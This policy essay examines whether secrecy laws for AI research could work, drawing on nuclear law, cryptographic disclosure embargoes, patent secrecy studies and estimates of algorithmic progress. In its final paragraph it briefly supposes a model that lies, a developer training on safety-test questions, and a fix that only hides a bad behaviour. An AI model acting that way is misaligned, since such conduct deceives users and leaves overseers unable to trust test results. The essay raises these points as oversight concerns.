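Computer security has a compromise between immediate publication and secrecy. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and withholds the details while the maker writes a patch. This embargo has a deadline, so the maker cannot avoid embarrassment by doing nothing. Project Zero, Google's security research team, normally gives a maker 90 days. If a patch appears in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. Since 2025 it has also announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires, without describing the flaw.

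Anthropic's attack on HAWK followed a similar course. The designers withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the attack became public in July. qtonicquantum points out that they could act so quickly because Anthropic's early warning had given them weeks to check the mathematics. An embargo also gives the discoverers time to check their own work. On the same day, Anthropic published another attack, on a weakened version of a standard cipher. Coin Insider reports that Claude took about a week to develop it and that two researchers then spent nearly a month making sure it was correct.

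The embargo on the lattice papers was much shorter and went less smoothly. Anthropic shared its findings privately on November 16 and published them on November 30, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer with an advance copy, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left people like him to reassure the public. Knodel (2026) defends the delay in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* and blames the commentators who would not wait, but admits that announcing the review group also fed the rumors.

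Buterin suggests that researchers who have found something too dangerous to publish should at least name the affected algorithms and explain the scale of the problem. This would reduce false alarms and let users start replacing the right systems. Such disclosure works well for ordinary software, where a product may contain millions of lines of code and naming it does little to help an attacker find the flaw. In mathematics, the name of a broken algorithm may be a much bigger clue, particularly for a rival who can set thousands of AI agents to work on it.

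Secrecy can also cover only part of a paper. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) published its overall results but withheld the names of vulnerable private targets, the instructions for attacking them and the patches while disclosure was pending. The paper acknowledges that outsiders therefore cannot fully rerun the experiments. This is a real loss, but suppressing the whole study would have been a much greater one.

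Congress could write some of this into law by limiting secrecy to specified details and ending it on a fixed date. The law would need to give officials little power to extend the secrecy, because agencies renew nearly all patent secrecy orders, which would otherwise expire after a year.

Delayed disclosure works only if there is someone to warn and something they can fix. The cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding partly meet this condition, because replacements exist, but installing them everywhere could take years. A paper showing how to train a dangerous model at a tenth of the cost would not meet it at all. No software maker could issue a patch, and the method would be just as dangerous after 90 days. Supporters of open research would have to accept much longer secrecy or argue that the benefits of publishing the method were worth the danger.

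## Where would the line fall in AI research?

Most supporters of open research accept exceptions for dangerous findings, and MIRI's researchers want their restrictions to be as narrow as possible. Both groups need a definition that scientists can apply to their own results before telling anyone about them. Such a definition is much harder to write for AI than it was for nuclear weapons.

### What nuclear law could point to

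The Atomic Energy Act is broad because it covers "all data concerning" its three subjects, but the subjects are fairly clear. Two involve special nuclear material, and a laboratory can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is. The third is atomic weapons, and people rarely disagree about whether a device is one.

In AI, chips are the closest thing to nuclear material, but a law that made data about chips secret would protect chip designs, not training methods. A model is the closest thing to the weapon. Congress could make secret all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of frontier models, but the word "use" would cover too much. Millions of people use leading AI models, while hardly anyone uses atomic weapons, and a student who found a better way to phrase questions to a model would have created secret data.

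Even if an AI secrecy law left out the word "use", the word "design" would still be a problem, because similar techniques can train a chatbot, a translation system and a program that reads X-rays. The Energy Department presumes that mathematics and physics are unclassified, but it can still protect detailed weapon designs. An important advance in AI may be a few lines of mathematics, so the same presumption could exempt much of what the law was meant to cover.

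The old rule for uranium enrichment, which made a method secret once it showed "reasonable potential", may be a better template. An AI version could make a training method secret once it had produced a large saving on a model above a certain size. University groups could then work freely on small models. But researchers try methods on small models because the results often hold for larger ones, so many people might already know a method by the time it became secret.

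### Defining the idea

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count a new technique or piece of know-how as an algorithmic insight if it would "materially improve" an AI system, for instance by making it cheaper to run, more capable or easier to deploy. A company using this definition can leave an insight off its own list, but a secrecy law using it would cover far too much. It would cover a new prompt format, which they give as an example of a small insight, and a hobbyist's method for getting a model to run on an old phone, since that would make the model easier to deploy.

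The word "materially" does little to narrow the law's scope. By the RAND study's figures, a method that halves the cost of training is worth about eight months of ordinary progress, which surely counts as material. But much ordinary progress presumably comes from small improvements worth a few percent each. If the law covered them, nearly every AI engineer would be producing secrets, but if it didn't, a rival could collect enough of them to gain the same eight months.

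The definition would also miss some dangerous things. It leaves out model weights and raw datasets, which a separate law could cover, and attacks on ciphers, because breaking a cipher does not improve an AI system.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is narrower. It restricts only research that would lead toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, and it exempts work on particular applications. But inspectors would have to predict what a discovery will lead to. Google's researchers presented the transformer in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate text, so an inspector might well have exempted it as research on an application, although Scher and colleagues give it as an example of the rapid advances they fear. Yet the agreement would restrict the design of any more efficient AI chip, even for a customer who only wanted to run existing models on less electricity.

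The agreement's technical body could keep moving the line. It could also extend the restrictions to approaches unlike today's neural networks, such as brain-inspired AI, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. This flexibility is sensible in an inspection system but awkward in a criminal law, because people need to know what is illegal before they do it.

The plan does contain one much clearer rule, which is that training runs large enough to need monitoring could use only approved methods, for example from a published list that an engineer can easily check. But this rule would forbid every new method in those runs until someone approves it, including one that would only make a medical model more accurate.

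### Measuring the model

A threshold based on computing power is easier to apply, since a company can estimate before starting a training run whether it will exceed 10^26 operations. This works fairly well for model weights but badly for methods, which have no operation count of their own. A law covering every method used in a run above the threshold would include routine engineering and miss a breakthrough tested only on small models.

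A threshold based on training computation would also miss some strong models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 operations and that training gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, took about 5×10^24. Each total is at most a twentieth of what would have triggered the American rule of 2025 or would trigger China's draft rule. RAND's researchers add that techniques applied after the main training are often cheap, so a small team could use them to strengthen a model that anyone can download.

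Capability tests seem to track the actual danger more closely. The government already uses them to decide which models to review under the June 2026 order, but it keeps its criteria secret. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government should publish the thresholds even if the tests stay classified. For decades, export rules stated their thresholds as key lengths for encryption and performance figures for computer hardware, so companies could work out their own obligations.

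De Mooy is right that people need to know where the line is. But a model's skill at hacking is harder to measure than a key length listed in a product's specifications, because the result depends on which tools the testers give the model and how hard they try. Developers could also aim to stay just below a published threshold. Semafor cites a Politico report that the government's reviews would cover only top-tier American products and exempt cheaper software, which would leave out a cheap model that somebody later improves.

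Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest a more modest use for capability thresholds. The government would specify the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and if AI passed that point, companies would get incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. This seems a reasonable way to decide when stricter rules should begin, but it doesn't identify which results to keep secret. Testing for a threshold requires a working model, and by the time one exists, its engineers have known the methods behind it for months.

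Dangerous discoveries that AI makes in other fields are much easier to define. A law could cover, for example, unpublished, practical attacks on widely used ciphers. Cryptographers can often test whether an attack recovers a key, and they know which ciphers are widely used. The law would miss an attack that is impractical today and becomes practical next year, but most researchers could tell whether the law applied to them. However, it would not protect the training methods that worry MIRI and Aschenbrenner.

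### Three discoveries under present law

Suppose an American company with no relevant government contract makes three discoveries at its own expense. Its engineers find a training method that halves computing costs and a safety technique that also makes models more capable. Its AI finds an attack on a widely used cipher. The table shows when each US regime would apply.

| Regime | Training method | Safety technique | Attack on a cipher |
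|---|---|---|---|
| Executive classification | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply to the company's discovery; officials can classify their own analysis of it |
| Atomic Energy Act | Does not apply | Does not apply, unless the technique reveals nuclear secrets | Does not apply |
| Secrecy order | Only if the company applies for a patent, from the date of the order | The same, but a defense agency is less likely to want an order | Only if someone applies for a patent on a device or process that uses the attack |
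| Export control | Not at present; if Commerce adds the method to its list or sends a letter, from the next private disclosure to a foreigner | The same | Possibly now, from the first private disclosure to a foreigner |

The company could currently publish the training method without breaking any of these laws, but China's draft list explicitly includes training techniques.

Export law may already apply to the cipher attack because the Commerce Control List includes products designed to defeat encryption and the technology for developing them. An unpublished attack might count as such technology, though an exception lets American companies share much of it with their own foreign employees. The company could still generally avoid the license requirement by publishing the attack.

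A secrecy order is an especially poor fit for a discovery made by AI. OpenAI and Anthropic say the weaknesses they found are in "the underlying mathematics", and nobody can patent abstract mathematics. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human can be an inventor under US patent law. If an AI finds an attack on its own, there may never be a valid patent application for the government to place under a secrecy order.

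### When safety research improves capabilities

The second discovery in the table has a real counterpart in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People choose which of two answers they prefer, and a program learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the main model to give answers that the program scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017 as a way to get AI systems to pursue goals that people find hard to write down.

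RLHF also made language models far more useful. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat RLHF as a clear example of a valuable algorithmic insight. They write that if an adversary had obtained it before publication, it would have improved the usability and alignment of any language model the adversary could train, and the advantage would have compounded with each new model.

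RAND's definition therefore covers RLHF. The draft agreement covers it only if getting better answers from a model counts as making the model more capable. A threshold based on computing power would probably have missed RLHF, because the technique worked on a small model.

Lawmakers could exempt safety research, but officials would then have to judge a researcher's purpose. A company can honestly describe a method for making models follow instructions as a safety measure or as a product improvement. The plan by Fist and colleagues has the same difficulty. It would move resources from risky research toward work that makes further automation safer, but a single project may fit both descriptions.

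Judging a method by its effects would be more consistent, but it would have restricted RLHF and denied other developers a technique they needed to make their own models behave well. The draft agreement partly avoids this problem because its publication ban covers only research in the prohibited class. Officials could put a technique like RLHF in the controlled class, where scientists could continue their work under monitoring and still publish it. Other developers would then get the safety benefit, but rivals would also get the improvement in capability.

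### More results than officials can read

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased AI model had largely produced. They cover 372 groups of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. An average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which OpenAI sells to the public.

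Mathematicians struggled to keep up with OpenAI's manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them a day after release because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his area, number theory, and thought only seven were relevant. Another mathematician found even the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming. Some papers were also badly written. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls a senior colleague who could not make sense of the paper on one of his favorite problems.

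A government reviewer would have had to screen the same 722 manuscripts with less expertise. At two minutes each, the time patent screeners reportedly spend on an application, one official could have finished in three working days but would have understood very little. Spending a day on each would have taken about three years.

Under a case-by-case rule, anything can be published until an official objects, so OpenAI could have published the whole collection before any official had read it. The rule would work only if the company had to submit its results and wait for a decision. Even then, officials might miss an important result with a harmless-sounding title.

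Under a born-secret rule, any result that fitted the definition would be secret at once, even before officials had read it. This would include any such results among the thousands of attempts that OpenAI did not publish. But the company would have to find those results itself, and some might be stored in a computer log that no human had read. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of a smaller set of AI results while crediting the mathematical arguments to AI. A secrecy law would similarly have to assign responsibility for recognizing danger. An intent requirement like the one in the nuclear law would again reward companies for not checking their results carefully, but if the law also punished honest mistakes, a company's safest course would be to publish almost nothing.

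A temporary hold would probably work better than either. Results in a few named subjects could stay secret for, say, 30 days and then become public unless an official extended the secrecy and gave a reason. If officials fell behind, some dangerous results would become public, but harmless ones would not stay secret for years just because nobody had read them. The Pentagon's paper backlog of roughly 140 million pages suggests that officials would fall behind.

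That backlog is one reason the Pentagon is trying automation. The day before OpenAI's release, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Air Force to begin a small trial of AI tools for classification within 180 days. If it succeeds, the system would eventually become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon memo orders AI classification pilot within 180 days*. Josh Wallin, a defense researcher at the Center for a New American Security, thinks automation could correct documents that are over-protected or mislabeled. But Wallin warns that it could produce wrong classifications faster, and that people will always have to supervise it.

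Software should be best at applying a classification guide that already specifies which facts are secret. No such guide exists for new mathematics. The classifier that Anthropic built with nuclear weapons officials was 96% accurate in preliminary tests, but its makers knew roughly what to look for. Even with that accuracy, software would misjudge about 29 of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts.

Checking proofs by computer would help a little, because an attack that doesn't work is not worth classifying. About 42% of the main results in the October release came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Lean can establish that a theorem is true, but not whether it would help someone break a cipher. To judge that, officials would need an AI reviewer that understands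 the work about as well as the model that produced it. A weaker reviewer may fail to follow the argument. A public version of ChatGPT called one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination" when the mathematician writing in Information Age asked about it.

The most capable reviewer may therefore be the company's own unreleased model. The June order already provides for the government to borrow such models before release. Officials could in principle use a borrowed model to screen the results it had produced, but they would be relying on the company's system to identify what the company should not publish.

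## Could the secret be kept long enough to matter?

Even if officials could pick out the right results, a secrecy law would only delay when other people learn them. The delay needed depends on its purpose. An attack on a cipher should stay secret until people have replaced the cipher, which may take years. Aschenbrenner hoped for a lead of one or two years over China. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, so keeping a secret for two years would hardly help them.

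Others can also discover a secret independently while it is still being kept. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a form of public-key cryptography. GCHQ did not reveal his work until 1997, but it had the method to itself for only about four years, because three researchers at MIT invented essentially the same method, now called RSA, and published it in 1977.

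### A bomb design from public sources

In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to learn how easily another country could design a nuclear weapon. The name referred to whichever country would be next to get the bomb. The laboratory hired David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with new PhDs and no weapons experience, to design an explosive with a "militarily significant yield" using only unclassified information and basic computing and technical support. Robert Selden, who had a similar background, replaced Pipkorn the following year.

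The physicists chose an implosion bomb, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a nuclear core, although a simpler type would probably have taken less time. They finished the design in April 1967, after about three person-years of work. The laboratory's weapons experts apparently found it credible, and one told the physicists it was comparable to the Hiroshima bomb. The government released a summary in 2003 but blacked out much of it, so outsiders cannot check that judgment in detail.

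The result suggests that by the mid-1960s secrecy could no longer stop a small, capable team from designing a bomb. But the team only produced a design, and never made any plutonium or built anything. The physicists also had two big advantages over the Manhattan Project: they knew that a bomb would work, and they could read 20 years of published physics. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how long a new nuclear secret lasts.

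### What Soviet spies gained

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after Hiroshima. It was a copy of the American plutonium bomb because the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, wanted a proven design and overruled scientists who had a lighter one of their own. According to MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular history on a company's website, the consensus among historians is that espionage saved the Soviets one to two years.

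American forecasts offer a rough check on that figure. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, some physicists estimated in 1946 that the Soviets would need about five years to build a bomb. They did not know how much Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had told the Soviets, and the bomb came in 1949, two years earlier than they predicted. The two-year gap could match the figure by luck, because other forecasts were much further off. Arthur Compton, who had directed the wartime laboratory in Chicago, said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970.

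One or two years seems a small gain from such a thorough theft. One reason is that Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, could not tell most of his colleagues about the spying. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), drawing on the historian David Holloway, says he instead proposed promising lines of research and suggested ideas in seminars. His colleagues then did the research themselves. The Soviets also had to find uranium. The New York Review of Books reports that they brought it from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and used prisoners to mine new deposits in Central Asia.

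If the estimate is right, perfect security at Los Alamos would have delayed the Soviet bomb by a year or two at most. That would have been useful, but the need for factories and uranium held the Soviets back longer than secrecy did. The need for chips might similarly delay a rival who learned an AI training method, but it would do much less to delay one who learned how to break a cipher. The Algorithmic Bridge's *You Won't Have Access to the AI Frontier for Much Longer* points out that anyone who learns of a mathematical breakthrough can use it almost immediately.

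### When silence gives a secret away

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, Flerov went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and almost nothing else on fission. The leading researchers in the field, including the Americans, had all stopped publishing on it. Flerov concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

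It is unclear how much Flerov's letter achieved, because spies had already told Moscow about British bomb research. But Flerov inferred without help from spies that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, because he noticed that papers on fission were missing from the journals in a library.

Kevin Buzzard, the number theorist who looked through some of OpenAI's October manuscripts, made a similar inference in late November 2026. According to Digi24, a Romanian news site relaying a report in *The Times*, he was struck by the lack of work on encryption in the mathematics that AI companies were publishing. He thought they were probably hiding such results or selling them to the government. Marcus du Sautoy, a mathematician at Oxford, also suspected that the silence meant somebody had already succeeded. OpenAI and Anthropic's joint statement of December 5 showed that Buzzard was right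 about the hiding, but there is no public evidence of a sale.

Neither man learned a method this way. Silence only gives a rival a reason to look, which can be valuable when the search is expensive and might fail. Rumors can then narrow the search. Rahul Santhanam, a computer scientist at Oxford, told *The Times* about rumors that the companies had found efficient ways to factor large numbers, the problem RSA depends on.

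A narrow secrecy law makes this problem worse, because removing only the dangerous papers from a busy field leaves a gap that shows where the danger is. Officials could hide the gap by holding back harmless papers too, but then the law would no longer be narrow. Missing papers on training methods would reveal less, because the leading AI companies already publish so little about them that nobody would notice one more absence. But the companies have to sell their models, and rivals can learn from a product that an approach works, as they did from OpenAI's first reasoning model.

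### What a lead in methods is worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the underlying estimate as 8.4 months, based on 231 language models, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

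This rate gives a simple way to estimate how much extra computing power a rival needs because of secrecy. If the rival always learns the leader's methods *T* months late, it needs as much computing power to match the leader's performance as the leader's methods of *T* months ago required, which is 2^(*T*/8) times what the leader needs today. A lag of eight months doubles the rival's requirement. A lag of 16 months quadruples it, so the rival would need 4×10^26 operations to match a model that the leader trained with 10^26.

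Chip controls multiply this handicap. Aschenbrenner estimated that they raised Chinese companies' computing costs about threefold, so a company whose methods were also 16 months behind would pay about 12 times as much as an American one.

A factor of four can amount to a short lead, though. The computing power behind frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year, by the RAND study's figures. A rival that has as many chips as the leader and adds more at the same rate would reach the leader's present level in about six months, because its computing power and its outdated methods would both keep improving. A secret that holds for 16 months may therefore give the leader a lead of only about six months.

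Most newer estimates of the rate of progress are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of ability and compares the models' scores with the computing power used to train them. Its central estimate is that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of six each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence and gives a best guess of a factor of ten a year. The table applies the same calculation to each rate.

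| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing power needed | Halving time | Extra computing power for a rival 16 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 4 times |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 11 times |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 22 times |

These numbers are all very imprecise. The range in the study by Ho and colleagues is from no improvement to 50-fold a year, and Epoch AI's 80% interval is from twofold to 50-fold.

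*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives an even higher figure. It measures how quickly developers find ways to use less compute to reach a level of ability that somebody has already reached. Scher estimates a 16-fold or 60-fold improvement a year, depending on how he averages the data, but the results for individual levels of ability range from about twofold to 30,000-fold. The rate is also a poor guide to the value of secrecy because part of it comes from distillation, which works even if the rival never learns the leader's methods.

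The calculation also depends on generous assumptions, mainly that nothing leaks and that the rival discovers nothing for itself. If the rival steals or rediscovers enough to make up half the lag, a 16-month secret puts it behind by a factor of two instead of four. Two other assumptions are that extra chips can always make up for worse methods and that the leader keeps improving at the old pace. But the eight-month figure comes from a period when researchers published most of their ideas, and the leader might slow down too if everyone stopped publishing.

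Faster progress makes each month of secrecy more valuable, but it also makes each secret obsolete sooner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that an insight's "shelf life" can range from weeks to years and ends when someone finds a better method or independently discovers the same one. At Epoch AI's rate, a method that halves training costs is worth less than four months of ordinary progress instead of eight. To stay 16 months ahead, a government would have to protect a steady stream of discoveries, and one well-placed spy could expose all of them.

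Some of a company's lead may come from its data rather than its methods. Epoch AI suspects that much of the measured progress comes from better training data. A company can guard a large dataset more easily than an idea, but customers can recover some of the dataset's value by distillation. In one early case, developers used a larger model to train a smaller one that kept 97% of the larger model's abilities, for about 3% of the computing power.

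### Cheap ideas and expensive proof

Whether rivals will rediscover a method depends partly on how much it costs to find. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates, from the original papers, how much computing power it took to develop each of 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half needed less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips, which would have cost roughly $250,000 in 2025. The transformer's inventors used eight older chips that together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100.

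Secrecy would be hard to maintain if half of the useful ideas are within reach of a university department, because many people could find them independently and a government could not watch them all. Scher considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable. Barnett also concludes that American chip controls are unlikely to slow the search for better algorithms in rival countries.

Developing new ideas took more computing power than Barnett's figures show, as he acknowledges. Papers leave out many failed experiments, and often the later, larger tests that persuaded companies to rely on an idea. He also had no access to the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI. The computing power used to develop new ideas has been more than doubling each year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s.

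Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the later tests matter a great deal. They trained small transformers and compared them with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to about 10^22 operations, which was typical of notable models in 2023, they estimated the original transformer's advantage at about 350-fold. Most of the other improvements they tested saved less than half the computing power, and saved about the same share at every size.

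They estimate that the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, counted in doublings. The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so the exact figures may be far off. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a separate review that also found the largest advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate.

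The two findings fit together if finding a good idea takes little compute but proving its value takes a lot. A researcher with eight chips might invent something as important as the transformer, see a small improvement, and move on. A leading company knows which of a hundred modest ideas becomes enormously valuable in a large model. A rival with few chips would struggle to work that out alone, so secrecy and chip controls strengthen each other here. Unfortunately, this is also the easiest kind of secret to leak, because the name of the right idea may be enough.

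Officials would find it hard to protect an idea in time if it looked modest in small experiments. They would have little reason to classify it until a company had tested it at scale, and by then its inventors might have published it.

The findings of Gundlach and colleagues also weaken the lead-time sum. If most of the measured progress came from using the transformer in ever larger models, a rival that already had the transformer could get most of the same gains by buying more chips. A developer that had learned nothing new since the original transformer of 2017 would have been six years behind in 2023. By the simple sum, that lag would have put it at a disadvantage by a factor of about 500. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures for a typical notable model of that year, the factor would have been about ten. Those figures leave out better data and reinforcement learning, so the true factor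 was probably higher. Still, keeping recent methods secret may handicap a rival much less than the headline rates imply, unless one of those methods matters as much as the transformer did.

### What AI researchers change

All these estimates mainly describe discoveries by people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that improving algorithms is largely intellectual work, which AI may take over relatively early, and that this could make progress even faster. The paper applies this point to monitoring, but the same speed would also shorten the time a secret could be kept.

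Advanced AI would make independent discovery much more likely. A method is safe from rediscovery mainly when few people are able to find it and most of them are busy with something else. A company with a capable model can run thousands of copies and assign some to any problem a rival seems to be keeping quiet about. OpenAI and Anthropic found cryptographic weaknesses within months of each other, and neither had to wait for an exceptionally talented researcher to take an interest.

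Automating research could reduce leaks by employees, because a company would have fewer people who might talk. But a thief who copied one of the models doing the research might be able to use it to reproduce the company's methods.

Keeping a method secret for a short time could still matter more if AI sped up research. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the computing power needed for a given ability would halve in about 24 days instead of eight months. A rival seven weeks behind would then need four times the leader's computing power. A government that could not keep a method secret for two years might manage seven weeks, provided the rival did not have equally good AI researchers of its own.

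That speed may never arrive, because AI researchers still need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI leans toward thinking this will be a serious bottleneck. If so, a rival with plenty of AI researchers but few chips would produce many promising ideas without learning which ones work in large models. A leading company's test results would then stay valuable for longer.

Even this would not be enough for the decades-long halt that MIRI's researchers want. A hidden project that used AI models to do research could start from today's public methods and rediscover whatever the law had kept secret, so the halt would depend on finding the chips and keeping capable models away from them.

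## What secrecy costs research, safety and accountability

A secrecy law has costs even if no rival ever learns the secret. Nobody has measured these costs for AI, but economists have used the records of patent secrecy orders to estimate how keeping an invention secret affects research.

### What patent secrecy did to later inventions

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the largest case, the US patent office's secrecy orders during the Second World War. The office issued over 11,000 orders, covering about 4% of all patent applications and 45% of those in cryptography. It lifted nearly all the orders on November 30, 1945.

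Gross first looked at companies and other applicants that had patents before the war and received at least one secrecy order during it. The larger the share of their applications in a field that was put under secrecy orders, the less likely they were to patent in that field afterward. Applicants whose wartime applications in a field were all secret were about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s than applicants with almost no secret applications there, after adjusting for their prewar records. Among applicants with fewer than 20 prewar patents, the gap was 67 points. The orders had no clear effect on contractors of the government's wartime research office, presumably because they still had a customer.

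Some of these companies may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross doubts that this explains most of the drop, because large companies are usually the quickest to switch from patents to trade secrets, but here small companies reacted more strongly.

Gross then tested whether secrecy held back other inventors. Comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would have been misleading, because officials had chosen unusually important inventions to keep secret. Gross instead used the fact that the orders ended together, so inventions filed in 1940 had stayed secret for years and those filed in 1945 only for months. Among applicants without wartime research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by later patents than secret ones from 1940, relative to ordinary patents of the same type and year. The difference appeared mainly in patents filed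 three or four years later and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed research rather than prevented it. Across all applicants, Gross found no clear effect.

The orders also appear to have kept the inventions secret. New technical words from the titles of secret patents appeared in books and other patents no more often than other new words until 1945, when their use jumped.

de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied peacetime orders under the 1951 Act. Nobody can cite a patent that nobody has seen, so they looked one step back, at the older patents on which the secret inventions had built. They took 505 older patents behind inventions that had been secret for more than three years, and compared them with 1,244 older patents behind inventions that the government had left alone. The two groups matched in technology and age, and other inventors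 had cited them equally often until the secrecy orders began.

While the secrecy orders lasted, the patents behind secret inventions each received about 1.35 fewer citations, against an average of 3.31. That is a fall of about 40%, or 29% using a statistical method better suited to small counts. The gap had not closed five years after the secret patents became public.

Two further results make this more convincing. Orders lasting less than a year, which hardly delayed publication at the time, had no detectable effect. The loss also came mostly from inventors far away, while those within 500 kilometers cited the older patents about as often as before, perhaps because they heard about new work in other ways. However, officials may have kept orders longest in subjects where civilian interest was about to fade anyway, and matching on past citations would not catch this.

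Neither study gives a number that applies to AI. The leading AI companies already keep most of their methods secret, so a secrecy law would withhold less from the public than secrecy orders on patent applications do. De Rassenfosse and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to voluntary secrecy. On the other hand, many of the patents they studied concerned technologies such as radar and explosives, while a better training method can help almost anyone who builds an AI system. AI also moves faster. The secrecy orders in their full sample lasted about four years on average, and an AI method kept secret that long would probably be obsolete by the time it was released.

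If AI followed the wartime pattern, a secrecy law would barely affect companies with government contracts, but small companies without them would leave the field. A law that hid training methods would also reduce follow-on research, which MIRI's researchers might say is exactly what they want, but it would slow people trying to make the resulting models safe too.

### When secrecy hides a danger

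In 1944 the Manhattan Project was enriching uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. To keep the bomb secret, the Army told most of the staff nothing about how it worked. Officers knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed and assumed that smaller amounts were safe to store. They did not know that a far smaller amount can start a chain reaction when dissolved in water, because water slows neutrons.

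Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, saw workers moving uranium solution in large containers and realized they would do the same with enriched uranium. Los Alamos then sent Richard Feynman to inspect the plant. He later recalled telling the managers that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for their safety unless they learned how the physics worked. The Army gave way, Feynman explained neutrons to the staff, and engineers redesigned parts of the plant.

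Much of the colorful detail in this story comes from Feynman, who enjoyed telling it, but it is clear that the secrecy rules kept the group with the knowledge apart from the group with the uranium. The stricter levels of security that RAND describes for AI companies would divide knowledge in the same way, so an engineer who deploys a model might not know of a fault that the training team had seen.

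Secret work can also be very safe. The US Navy has operated nuclear reactors since 1955 and keeps their designs secret. It reports more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the program for over three decades, made one office responsible for each reactor from design to disposal and insisted on interviewing the program's officers himself. The Navy also sent new designs to safety experts at the civilian nuclear regulator, who had clearances but did not work for Rickover.

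The Navy's reactor safety record rests partly on its own reporting, but a serious accident would be hard to hide. The record shows that secrecy and safety are compatible when somebody independent can see everything. AI would be a harder case, partly because its methods change every few months, while the Navy builds a few reactor designs and keeps them for decades. The Navy's outside reviewers had also trained in the large, open field of civilian reactor engineering. Classifying frontier AI methods would shrink the open field that AI reviewers would have to come from.

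### What outsiders could no longer check

Outside scientists can be badly wrong when they lack the relevant evidence. In 1979 a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, found their explanation plausible in the 1980s. He and his colleagues could not visit the city until after the Soviet Union collapsed. They then mapped the cases and found that they lay in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

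If AI methods were secret, outsiders could still test any model that a company sold to the public. They could show, for instance, that it sometimes lies, but would struggle to find out why. They could not check whether the developer had trained it on the questions in a safety test, or whether a claimed fix had removed a bad behavior or only made it harder to detect.

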